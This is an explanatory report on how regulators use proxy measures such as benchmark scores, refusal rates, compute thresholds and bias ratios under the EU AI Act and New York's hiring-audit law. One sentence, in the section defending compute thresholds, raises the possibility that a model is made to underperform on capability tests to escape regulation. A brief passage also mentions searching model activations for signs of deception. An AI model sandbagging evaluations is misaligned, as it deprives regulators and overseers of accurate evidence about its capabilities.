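# Proxy measures of AI model behaviour in regulation: validity and early warning

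## What a proxy measure is and how regulation uses one

A proxy measure is something measurable that people use in place of an outcome or property that they cannot measure directly, or cannot measure in time. Doctors, for example, monitor blood pressure to judge a patient's risk of stroke before one occurs. Regulators of artificial intelligence have a similar difficulty because they enforce duties about outcomes, such as adequate mitigation of risk, that cannot be measured directly. Regulators and developers instead measure a model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks), the share of dangerous requests it refuses, a signal from inside the model, or the computing power used to train it. These are all fairly easy to measure, but people disagree about how well they indicate the outcome.

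### Why regulators cannot simply measure the outcome

European rules for the most advanced AI models cover, among other things, chemical and biological attacks, large-scale cyber attacks and the loss of human control over a model. Such outcomes are rare, so a developer could release a dangerous model and see nothing happen for years. If a model raised the chance of a catastrophic attack to 1% a year, there would still be about a 97% chance of no attack in the first three years, so a regulator could learn very little from a clean record.

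Outcomes also arrive late, since a developer has to decide whether a model is safe enough before anyone outside has used it. Some outcomes are too dangerous to produce on purpose. For example, nobody can run a trial that gives a model to half of a group of aspiring bioweapon makers and then compares the casualties. Evaluators therefore measure something related to the outcome instead. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for AI developers, lists methods that include simulations, studies of what people achieve with and without a model's help, and "proxy evaluations for classified materials".

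People disagree about what would count as measuring other properties. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) collects complaints from critics that compliance with European AI law may be impossible to measure, because no agreed benchmarks exist for bias or for interpretability (how far people can understand why a model produces its outputs). *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) finds no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or case law that clarifies what the law means by an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The paper's running example is software that detects melanoma, which can miss a cancer or alarm a healthy patient. A developer who picks a metric and a pass mark also decides, perhaps without noticing, how to weigh one error against the other.

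### What European law asks of developers

The central provision, Article 55 of the EU AI Act, covers providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Providers are, roughly, the companies that develop a model and put it on the market. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, like the models behind chatbots. Systemic risk comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale through the European market.

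Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article contains no scores or pass marks. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and keep the model and its infrastructure adequately secure.

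The European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice fills in some of the detail. Until European standards bodies produce formal standards, a provider may rely on the Code to show that it complies. A provider that follows neither the Code nor formal standards must show "alternative adequate means" of complying. Under the Code, a provider estimates the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, compares the result with criteria for acceptable risk, and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. It keeps monitoring the model after release. If the model contributes to a serious incident, the provider must file a first report within a set number of days of learning of the model's involvement. The deadline ranges from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

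The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. One set covered safety, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

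### From requirement to decision

A hypothetical developer gives its model 2,000 weapons-related prompts. The model refuses 1,984 and answers 16, and the developer reports the 99.2% refusal rate to the regulator as evidence that it has adequately mitigated the risk of misuse. The figure is relevant, since the European Commission's Code lists training a model to refuse certain requests among its examples of safety mitigations. But the regulator would have to make several further inferences to conclude from this figure that the risk has been adequately mitigated.

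The chain begins with the requirement, which is the outcome or duty as the law words it. In this case, the duty is to mitigate systemic risk. The developer then needs a construct, the abstract property that a test is meant to measure. Here it is presumably the model's tendency to withhold help from people who want to build weapons. The step from requirement to construct is a legal inference that a model with this property satisfies the duty or some definite part of it. This inference is not obvious, because the duty concerns the risk that remains after all mitigations, and refusal is only one of them. The Code's examples also include filtering a model's inputs and outputs and restricting access to vetted users.

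In choosing these 2,000 prompts, the developer assumes that they match what real attackers would ask, how they would word it, and how persistent they would be. A person, or quite often another AI model, then marks each reply as a refusal or a failure, and the developer adds up the marks. This method assumes that the marks are correct and that all failures are equally serious. Sixteen failures give a score of 99.2% whether the replies paraphrase an encyclopedia or provide usable instructions.

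A threshold separates passing scores from failing ones. Whoever sets it infers that the risk on the passing side is acceptable. Counting refusals cannot establish that, because whether the risk is acceptable depends partly on how much harm people are willing to tolerate. The hypothetical developer implies a threshold by using the word "adequately" but does not state it. The Code deals with this by having providers define measurable tiers of risk, based chiefly on what a model can do, before they need them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers still choose how much risk to accept, but that they cannot loosen the criteria when a release date approaches.

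The last step is the decision to release, restrict or withhold the model. It relies on the inference that the test results will hold on the market, for the version users get and with the tools they attach to it. At this step, the European Commission's Code calls for a safety margin that allows for capabilities improving after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out everything the model can do, and users who get around the mitigations.

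The middle of this chain is familiar to social scientists, who have long had to measure things like democracy or prejudice. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels: a broad background concept, a "systematized" concept with an explicit definition, the instruments that measure it, and the individual measurements. They object that AI researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) gives the example of an evaluator who asks crowdworkers to label outputs as stereotyping or not without first defining stereotyping. The paper calls the resulting problems slippage between levels. The hypothetical developer risks the same problems if it writes weapons prompts before deciding what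 would count as misuse.

The gap between a proxy and what it stands for matters more for some claims than for others. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), contrasts the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, which anyone can check by testing its arithmetic, with the claim that it is intelligent, which nobody can check directly. The claim "The model refused 99.2% of these prompts" is similar to the calculator claim. The claim "Misuse risk is adequately mitigated" needs separate evidence about validity, the degree to which the score reflects or predicts what the developer says it does.

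Software can already check proxy measures against thresholds without human help. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes a program that reads a list of controls, each of which names a metric and an acceptance threshold. The program computes the metric, compares it with the threshold and records the control as "satisfied" or "not satisfied". It can be set to respond to a failure by logging it, sending an alert or halting the development pipeline. This makes the comparison quick and consistent, but whoever wrote the control decided that the metric suited the requirement, and the program does not catch a mistake in that decision.

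### Three uses in law, and the error that matters in each

The law can put one and the same number to different uses, and a wrong number does different damage in each.

One use of a proxy is as a trigger that determines whom the rules bind. The AI Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that bring it under Article 55 if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or FLOP, the elementary arithmetic steps that computers perform. The most serious error here is missing a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, because its provider then owes the regulator no systemic-risk evaluation or incident reports. Catching a harmless model mostly means extra paperwork. The law provides a remedy for both mistakes. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, according to the law firm Steptoe. A provider whose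 model meets the criteria can argue that it presents no systemic risk, according to another law firm, Taylor Wessing. The second remedy is more dependable because a provider caught by mistake has every reason to object, whereas a missed model can be designated only if somebody notices it.

A measure can also serve as evidence that a provider has met a duty, which is how the hypothetical developer wants to use its refusal rate. This use is common elsewhere in the AI Act. For example, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, have to declare levels of accuracy and the metrics behind them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that the Act handles performance indirectly, "through a set of proxy metrics", and never explicitly requires an AI agent to behave as people expect it to. When a measure is used as evidence, the more serious error is false assurance,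 where the regulator accepts the score and the model goes on sale with the risk still present. Rejecting a safe model also costs money and causes delay, but the provider can come back with better evidence.

Providers and regulators also watch signals after release. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) argues that compliance should be treated as a continuous signal from a system in use, rather than a one-off audit verdict, because no trial before release can anticipate everything users will do. The European Commission's Code suggests several methods for this stage, including user feedback, bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws), and searching public forums and known malware for patterns of use. An alarm that comes late or never does the most harm at this stage. False alarms also do harm, mainly because people stop responding to them.

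Timing matters for monitoring in a way it does not for a trigger. A leading indicator changes before a specified failure, early enough for someone to act on it, while a lagging indicator changes only once the failure has happened. A count of serious incidents is a lagging indicator of those incidents, however promptly providers report them. Near misses might give earlier notice, and under the Code, providers include patterns of near misses in their incident reports where these seem connected to the incident. Only a comparison with later failures can show whether near misses are a leading indicator.

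Lagging measures are still useful because they can expose bad tests. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, treats evaluation, documentation and incident reporting as a single pipeline, in which incidents reveal where the evaluations fell short. He adds that there is not yet an industry-wide system for feeding incident data back into evaluations.

### Behaviour, internal workings and inputs

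Proxy measures also differ in what they measure. Most of those in current use measure behaviour, which means that someone gives the model an input and scores the output. Benchmarks, refusal rates and attack success rates all work this way. Attack success rates come from red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses, and give the share of attempts that get the model to do what it should not. The main attraction of measuring behaviour is that behaviour is what eventually harms people, but a test covers only the behaviour that testers managed to provoke. Running the same test on two models also does not guarantee a fair comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement.

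A second approach looks at the model's internal workings, such as its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers can search these for patterns that accompany deception or dangerous knowledge. Under the European Commission's Code, providers give evaluation teams access to activations where appropriate, and to chains of thought, the text that some models write while working towards an answer. Chains of thought are a borderline case because they are outputs, but evaluators read them for clues about the process behind the final answer. This approach is appealing because, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. But a pattern in the activations is also a proxy, so someone has to show that it accompanies the behaviour in question.

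An "internal measurement" is any measurement that a developer makes of its own model, whether of the model's behaviour or of its internal workings. The hypothetical refusal rate is therefore an internal measurement, even though it measures only behaviour.

The remaining kind of proxy is an input, and training compute is the main example. A developer can estimate it before training has finished, without testing the model. Training compute is only indirectly linked to harm. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, which may be able to do more damage, but whether it does any depends on its safeguards and users.

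The same kind of measurement can have different legal uses. Benchmark scores usually serve as evidence, but under the European Commission's Code they also help determine whether a model needs an independent external evaluation. A provider may skip that evaluation if its model scores no higher than an already assessed model on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, and meets some further conditions. Training compute could appear in a safety case, though it would be an unusual argument for safety. In the AI Act it is the trigger for Article 55, so it largely determines which providers have to make the other measurements, even though it is the measurement furthest from any harm.

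## The view that a crude threshold suffices as a filter

Most people who want regulators to use training compute admit that it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call it "a very crude proxy for risk" but think it is the best available way to pick out the models that regulators should examine. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law article from the Institute for Law & AI, likewise treat a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. On this view, regulators need the threshold only to set aside, early and with little effort, the many models that are almost certainly not dangerous, and they don't have to rely on it to show that a model is dangerous.

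Compute is an input to training, so a compute threshold does not measure how a model behaves. If a developer trained two models with the same compute, one to refuse questions about weapons and the other to answer them, both would fall on the same side of the threshold. Supporters accept this because they rely on later tests to assess behaviour.

### What the thresholds count

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Pistillo and colleagues compare it to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance is more like the car's speed. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 1,000 of them would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and longer in practice because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

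Developers can also estimate the total from the model's design. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, then by six. By this rule, a model with 300 billion parameters trained on 5.6 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lowest threshold, 10^23. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the guidelines cover models that used this much compute and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Providers of these models must supply documentation and adopt a copyright policy, among other obligations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, had identified at least 201 models of this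 size.

The heavier duties of Article 55 start above 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. Providers that break the rules for general-purpose models can face fines of up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations, which applied until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature passed a bill with the same figure in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The state's later Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also uses 10^26. Developers of models above the threshold must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

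### Why supporters accept a crude measure

The case for a crude threshold starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller errors when predicting text. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if misused. They also attract more users, so more people suffer if they fail. These relationships are only approximate, because some abilities appear suddenly as errors shrink, and the harm a capable model does depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

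Supporters reply that the alternatives are worse filters. Capability tests are more closely tied to risk, but nobody can run them before there is a model to test, and a developer that wants to avoid regulation might make its model underperform. Compute is harder to manipulate, since a developer who cuts it usually ends up with a weaker model. It is also known early. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that developers know a few weeks before the main training run begins that a model will cross the threshold. That gives them time to secure the model against theft.

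Erben and colleagues wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, though the opinions are their own. Heim co-wrote all three works, so the agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate groups would be.

Outsiders can also check compute, because a cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model or its training data. Erben and colleagues also want developers to report two estimates, one from their hardware and one from the model's design, so that a large gap between them would alert the regulator. They are less confident about finding undeclared training runs, partly because it is unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand data from cloud companies.

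Another attraction of a high compute threshold is that it exempts most universities and small companies, which cannot afford such large training runs. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for one of 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments.

Proponents of this view propose that when a model crosses a crude threshold, regulators should impose only cheap, provisional requirements, and save costly or final ones for measures that track risk more closely. Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, starts some risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and investigates in depth only if it does.

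Article 55 is a difficult case for this principle because it requires providers to mitigate risks and secure their models as well as evaluate them. Heim and Koessler respond that the Code of Practice should base the mitigations required for a model on its evaluation results. The finished Code largely does this, since its risk tiers depend mainly on the model's capabilities.

### A presumption that providers can contest

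Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which roughly means that it can do at least as much as the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and can then argue that its model presents no systemic risk.

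The presumption mainly shifts the burden of producing evidence from the Commission to the provider. The Commission can impose duties without first establishing a model's capabilities, and the provider has to show why those duties should not apply, most plausibly with the results of capability tests. A better measure can therefore override the crude threshold if someone pays for the testing.

Before designating a model below 10^25, the Commission considers the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the model's capabilities and its number of users.

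In Article 51, "the most advanced models" presumably means the most advanced at any given time, so the legal definition changes as the technology improves, but the threshold stays at 10^25 until somebody changes it.

### How the link between compute and capability weakens

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose that efficiency improves threefold a year. Matching a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 would then take 10^25 ÷ 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, in 2026. The new model would be as capable as one that the presumption covered three years earlier, but its training compute would be only 1/27 of the threshold, so its provider would not have to evaluate it for systemic risk unless the Commission designated it.

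The true rate is uncertain, and small differences compound. If it is twofold a year, the same model would need 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026. If it is fivefold, the model would need 8 × 10^22, which is below the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler found only a few papers on the subject. Erben and colleagues describe the necessary experiments as prohibitively expensive and ask whether regulators could fund some of them.

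Lowering the threshold to keep pace would undo one of its main attractions, which is that it exempts smaller developers. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP costs about $260,000, which many startups and university laboratories can afford.

How much this matters depends on what the filter is for. If regulators mainly worry about capabilities that appear first in the newest models, they can accept that models below the threshold will gain older capabilities. Erben and colleagues favour this use and would aim the threshold at the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The case for a compute filter is much weaker if the worry is a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to build a weapon. A cheap model with that ability is as dangerous as an expensive one, unless defences have improved in the meantime, and it may be more dangerous because more people can afford to train it.

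Distillation causes a related problem, because a small "student" model trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher" acquires some of the teacher's ability for much less compute. The preamble to the AI Act includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but regulators still have to decide how much of the teacher's training compute to add to the student's total.

Developers also get more from the stages after the main training run. These stages usually used about 1% as much compute as the main run, so Heim and Koessler wanted to leave them out of the count, even though they could improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute would. DeepSeek then used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on these stages. Erben and colleagues concede that they would probably not have foreseen this shift a year earlier.

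Some models also perform better when they use more compute on each answer, as OpenAI's o1 does by reasoning at length before it replies. The training total does not include that compute, so the same model can be more or less capable depending on how much its user lets it use.

These changes may already have reversed the ranking of some prominent models. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A threshold well below both models' compute would still catch both, but one between the two would catch the older model and miss the newer one.

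### False alarms and missed models

Supporters point out that a filter can tolerate false positives, because they do little harm and providers can contest them. This is a good reply as long as the regulator has enough staff to deal with the extra models. It does not address efficiency gains and distillation, because these produce false negatives.

Erben and colleagues suggest comparing models' performance with their declared compute and investigating any that perform unusually well for their compute. This could expose both undeclared training runs and real gains in efficiency. But someone would have to test models below the threshold, which is some of the work the filter was meant to avoid.

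### Reach as another criterion

Regulators could also look at how many people use a model. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. That presumption covers only one of the criteria, and the Commission still has to decide whether the model poses systemic risk.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another external study for the JRC, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. They leave out people who only read AI-generated text, because otherwise almost every internet user would count. They are mainly concerned with bias. A model that leans slightly towards one side of a political question may have little effect on any one user, but it could shift public opinion if millions of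 people consult it. Such a model does not need to be especially capable, so a compute threshold could easily miss it. They expect these harms to be less severe than those from the most advanced capabilities, but describe them as "almost certainly materialising right now".

Under their proposal, every company that offers access to models and has enough users would send the regulator a monthly count, for each model, of the people who made more than a set number of requests. The regulator would then add up the counts across companies, because a company that rents out a model may count an app as one customer even if the app has thousands of users. They suggest that companies start reporting at some thousands of users, and that a model's reach count towards systemic risk only when it has millions of users.

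Röttger and colleagues reject easier substitutes such as download counts and surveys, because downloads do not show how many people use a model and users often do not know which model they are using. They leave open whether the AI Act allows regulators to demand the monthly figures. Reach can also be measured only after release, so it could supplement compute but not replace it as an early filter. In a third JRC study, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose using benchmarks to identify high-impact capabilities and updating the method every six months.

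### Updating the threshold

Article 51 lets the Commission amend the threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, when technology changes. More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, but better defences and a shortage of evaluators are reasons to raise it.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because they think the lower figure catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (90% interval 45 to 148). Even the higher threshold would therefore catch several times the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues want to single out. If training runs keep growing about fourfold a year, raising the threshold tenfold offsets only about 20 months of growth.

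Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year and a threshold that moves with the largest known training run, perhaps set at a tenth of its compute. A moving threshold would follow the frontier without new legislation each time. But it would make the law less predictable, since a developer's duties would depend on how much compute its rivals used.

The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold as of early October 2026. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised a news report on an internal Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The EU amended the AI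 Act in July, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) mentions no new threshold and reports that the systemic-risk duties stayed on schedule. Work on other systemic-risk criteria may take longer, since the internal note listed it among the Commission's lower priorities.

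## The view that legal requirements can be turned into tests and thresholds

Regulators can use a compute threshold to identify the models they should examine, but the threshold does not specify what the providers of those models must achieve. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risk, and two inspectors examining the same model could disagree about whether its provider has done so. Supporters of turning legal requirements into measurable ones want regulators to replace such judgements, as far as possible, with named tests and pass marks.

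Supporters of this view first argue that tests help regulators treat providers evenly. If nobody can test whether a provider has met a duty, enforcement depends on who inspects the provider and how well its lawyers argue. With a fixed test, different inspectors should get the same result, and the provider can run the test itself before release.

Supporters also argue that people can criticise an explicit number. Suppose a rule allows at most 1% of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards to succeed. Critics can object that 1% is too high or that the test attacks are too weak, and the regulator can change either. An official's private sense of what "adequate" means is much harder to criticise. Supporters can therefore accept that the first tests will be poor, as long as regulators publish and keep revising them.

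American employment regulators have used a behavioural proxy of this kind since the 1970s, so there is some experience to judge the idea by.

### The four-fifths rule

US federal agencies use guidelines from 1978 to identify hiring practices that may discriminate. They calculate each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the employer selects, and divide it by the highest group's rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a result below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the practice disproportionately disadvantages the group.

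For example, if an employer selects 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70, which is below the 0.80 threshold. The employer would have had to select 48 women to reach it.

The ratio is easy to compute, but it behaves badly at both extremes of size. If an employer selects 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, yet one more woman would raise it to 0.83. If a huge employer selects 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,000 of 10,000 women, the ratio is also 0.83, although chance could hardly explain a gap of 1,000 people. The guidelines therefore let agencies consider statistical significance as well. An employer can also defend a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary to the business, so the ratio opens an inquiry without deciding it. (Federal agencies have given such cases low priority since President Trump ordered them to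 in April 2025.)

The result also depends on which applicants the employer counts together. In this invented example, the employer fills two kinds of job:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 16 of 20 (80%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Office jobs | 32 of 80 (40%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.63 |
| Both together | 48 of 100 (48%) | 53 of 100 (53%) | 1.10 |

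Women do worse in both jobs, and both ratios fall below 0.80. But when the employer pools the figures for the two jobs, women appear to do slightly better than men, because most of the women applied for warehouse jobs, which were easier to get. An auditor who saw only the pooled figures would miss the disparity in each job.

### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 applies the same arithmetic to software that scores or sorts job candidates. Since July 2023, employers may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists the minimum calculations, which include selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. An impact ratio is the ratio from the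 four-fifths rule, but the city sets no pass mark. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law does not require employers to act when an audit finds a disparity. An employer with a ratio of 0.30 can publish it and keep using the tool, although the employer may be sued under other laws.

The law's history supports the claim that people can contest explicit numbers. Many tools score candidates without accepting or rejecting them, so the city needed a way to compare groups by score. An early version of its rules compared the groups' average scores, and the revised version compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues showed in *Local Law 144* (2023), using theoretical examples and real recruitment data, that both measures can miss bias because neither captures differences across the whole range of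 scores.

The revised measure can still fail. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a perfect impact ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, women get interviews at a ninth of the men's rate. An auditor could fix this by computing the ratio at the employer's actual cut-off. Filippi and colleagues could find this weakness, which the city's revision had not removed, because the city had written its formula down.

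Other parts of the law are less explicit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) report that they had problems with data reliability and the inclusion of demographic groups while writing software to automate the audits. They work for a company that sells such software. The city also lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which could hide a disparity, as in the warehouse example.

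Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had students check the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. A missing audit does not prove a violation, because the law covers only some tools and employers decide for themselves whether theirs are covered. Employers with embarrassing ratios therefore have a reason to decide that their tools are not covered.

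Enforcement has been weak as well. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can impose penalties starting at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department had fairly concrete duties to check, so making a duty testable does not guarantee that anyone will test it properly.

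### Discrimination and context

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, object that no single metric can capture what European law means by discrimination. European courts decide case by case which group has suffered a disadvantage, whom to compare it with, how large a disparity matters, and whether the employer had a good enough reason. In the warehouse example, a judge could not use the ratio to decide which comparison to make. The judge would probably compare applicants for the same job, but if the employer had been steering women away from office jobs, separate figures for each job would not show the whole problem.

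A ratio of selection rates also measures only who gets selected. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that harms such as stereotyping occur in everyday interactions that don't involve allocating jobs or money.

This is a serious objection to letting a metric decide cases automatically, but it doesn't rule out a milder version of the translation view. Wachter and colleagues themselves recommend giving courts a standard statistic as evidence, with judges still deciding what it means. The statistic measures disparity after accounting for a relevant factor, such as the job people applied for. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) similarly supplements the disparity figures required in New York's audits with reviews of the company's governance and risk assessment.

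### From the AI Act's principles to benchmark scores

The EU AI Act's duties are harder to turn into tests than requirements for hiring, where auditors have a simple outcome to count. The most thorough early attempt is COMPL-AI, a set of benchmarks for language models built by researchers at ETH Zurich, the research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) describes how they got from the law to a score.

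They began with six ethical principles in the Act's preamble and looked for every provision that could bear on a language model. They included duties for high-risk systems as well as for general-purpose models. Next they restated those duties as 18 technical requirements, using terms that AI researchers already study. They then searched for existing benchmarks and found usable ones for 12 of the requirements:

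| Principle | Requirements with benchmarks | Requirements without benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None | None |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and predictability; resilience to cyberattack | Corrigibility |
| Privacy and data governance | Suitability of training data; avoiding copyright infringement; user privacy | None |
| Transparency | Capabilities and limitations; interpretability; disclosure of AI presence; traceability | Explainability; general description; summary of risks; summary of evaluations |
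| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Absence of bias; absence of discrimination | None |
| Social and environmental well-being | Harmful content and toxicity | Environmental impact |

COMPL-AI derives no requirements from the principle of human agency and oversight, because that principle concerns how people deploy a system and COMPL-AI tests only the model. Six of its requirements have no benchmarks. Corrigibility, which here means how easily people can correct or reverse what a system has done, has no agreed technical definition, and researchers have no adequate way to measure explainability. COMPL-AI assesses the other four through forms or summaries of its other results.

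The requirement to disclose that a system is an AI translates most directly into a test. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. COMPL-AI asks the model 74 yes-or-no questions, some of them misleading, and records how often it correctly denies being human.

Other tests match the legal requirements less closely. For interpretability, the Act requires that people who use a high-risk system be able to interpret its output. COMPL-AI measures calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, but a well-calibrated model may still give its users no idea why it produced an answer. For cybersecurity, Article 55 requires providers to protect the model and its infrastructure. COMPL-AI tests whether users can trick the model with hostile prompts, so a high score doesn't show whether the model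 is protected against theft.

COMPL-AI converts each result to a number from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and takes simple averages at each stage. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, scored 0.90 on robustness and 0.77 on resilience to cyberattack, which average to about 0.83 for technical robustness and safety. Its scores on the other four principles were 1.00, 0.71, 0.68 and 0.98, and the average of all five is 0.84. That was the highest overall score among the 12 models tested, and the lowest was 0.72. All 12 models are now several generations old.

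Guldimann and colleagues chose simple averages because the Act does not rank its requirements. The score still depends on whether they group the requirements by principle before averaging. GPT-4 Turbo scores 0.84 with the grouping and 0.81 without it.

Averaging causes a bigger problem when the law requires a provider to meet every duty. All 12 models scored zero on traceability because none had a built-in watermark to identify its text as machine-made. A good toxicity score can make up for that zero in an average, but it would not excuse a provider from a legal duty to mark such text. Every model also scored 1 on user privacy, because the benchmark could not detect memorised personal data in any of them. As a result, all the models scored 0.98 or more on the overall privacy principle, which added about 0.2 to each total but barely distinguished them.

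Guldimann and colleagues state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that they cannot convert its scores into conclusions about compliance until concrete compliance standards exist. They do say that none of the models complied fully, mainly because the developers disclosed too little about training and data. They also note that legal language deliberately leaves room for judges' discretion, so some of the vagueness they had to remove was intentional.

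The French bank BNP Paribas has nevertheless built COMPL-AI's requirements into its model reviews. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that scores the 12 measurable requirements and lets reviewers open each score to see the tests and answers behind it. People need this information to contest a score. Before the bank had this tool, when a reviewer asked why a model had scored 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI, someone had to search a 209-line log to find the ten answers responsible.

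The dashboard also sorts scores into bands, with boundaries at 0.40 and 0.70. Quériaux and colleagues describe these boundaries as policy choices that do not come from the Act. Their first version fixed the requirements in the code, so the team had to release new software each time someone successfully disputed a weight. They now keep the weights in a separate file that the bank can change. This is roughly what supporters of translation hope for, but it also allows the bank to lower its own pass marks.

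### Pairing capabilities with safeguards

COMPL-AI has no principled way to choose a pass mark. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, proposes to derive one from the amount of harm that society will accept. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts with a risk tolerance, such as a maximum yearly probability of a given amount of damage. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set this tolerance, as they do in aviation, where the US authority allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

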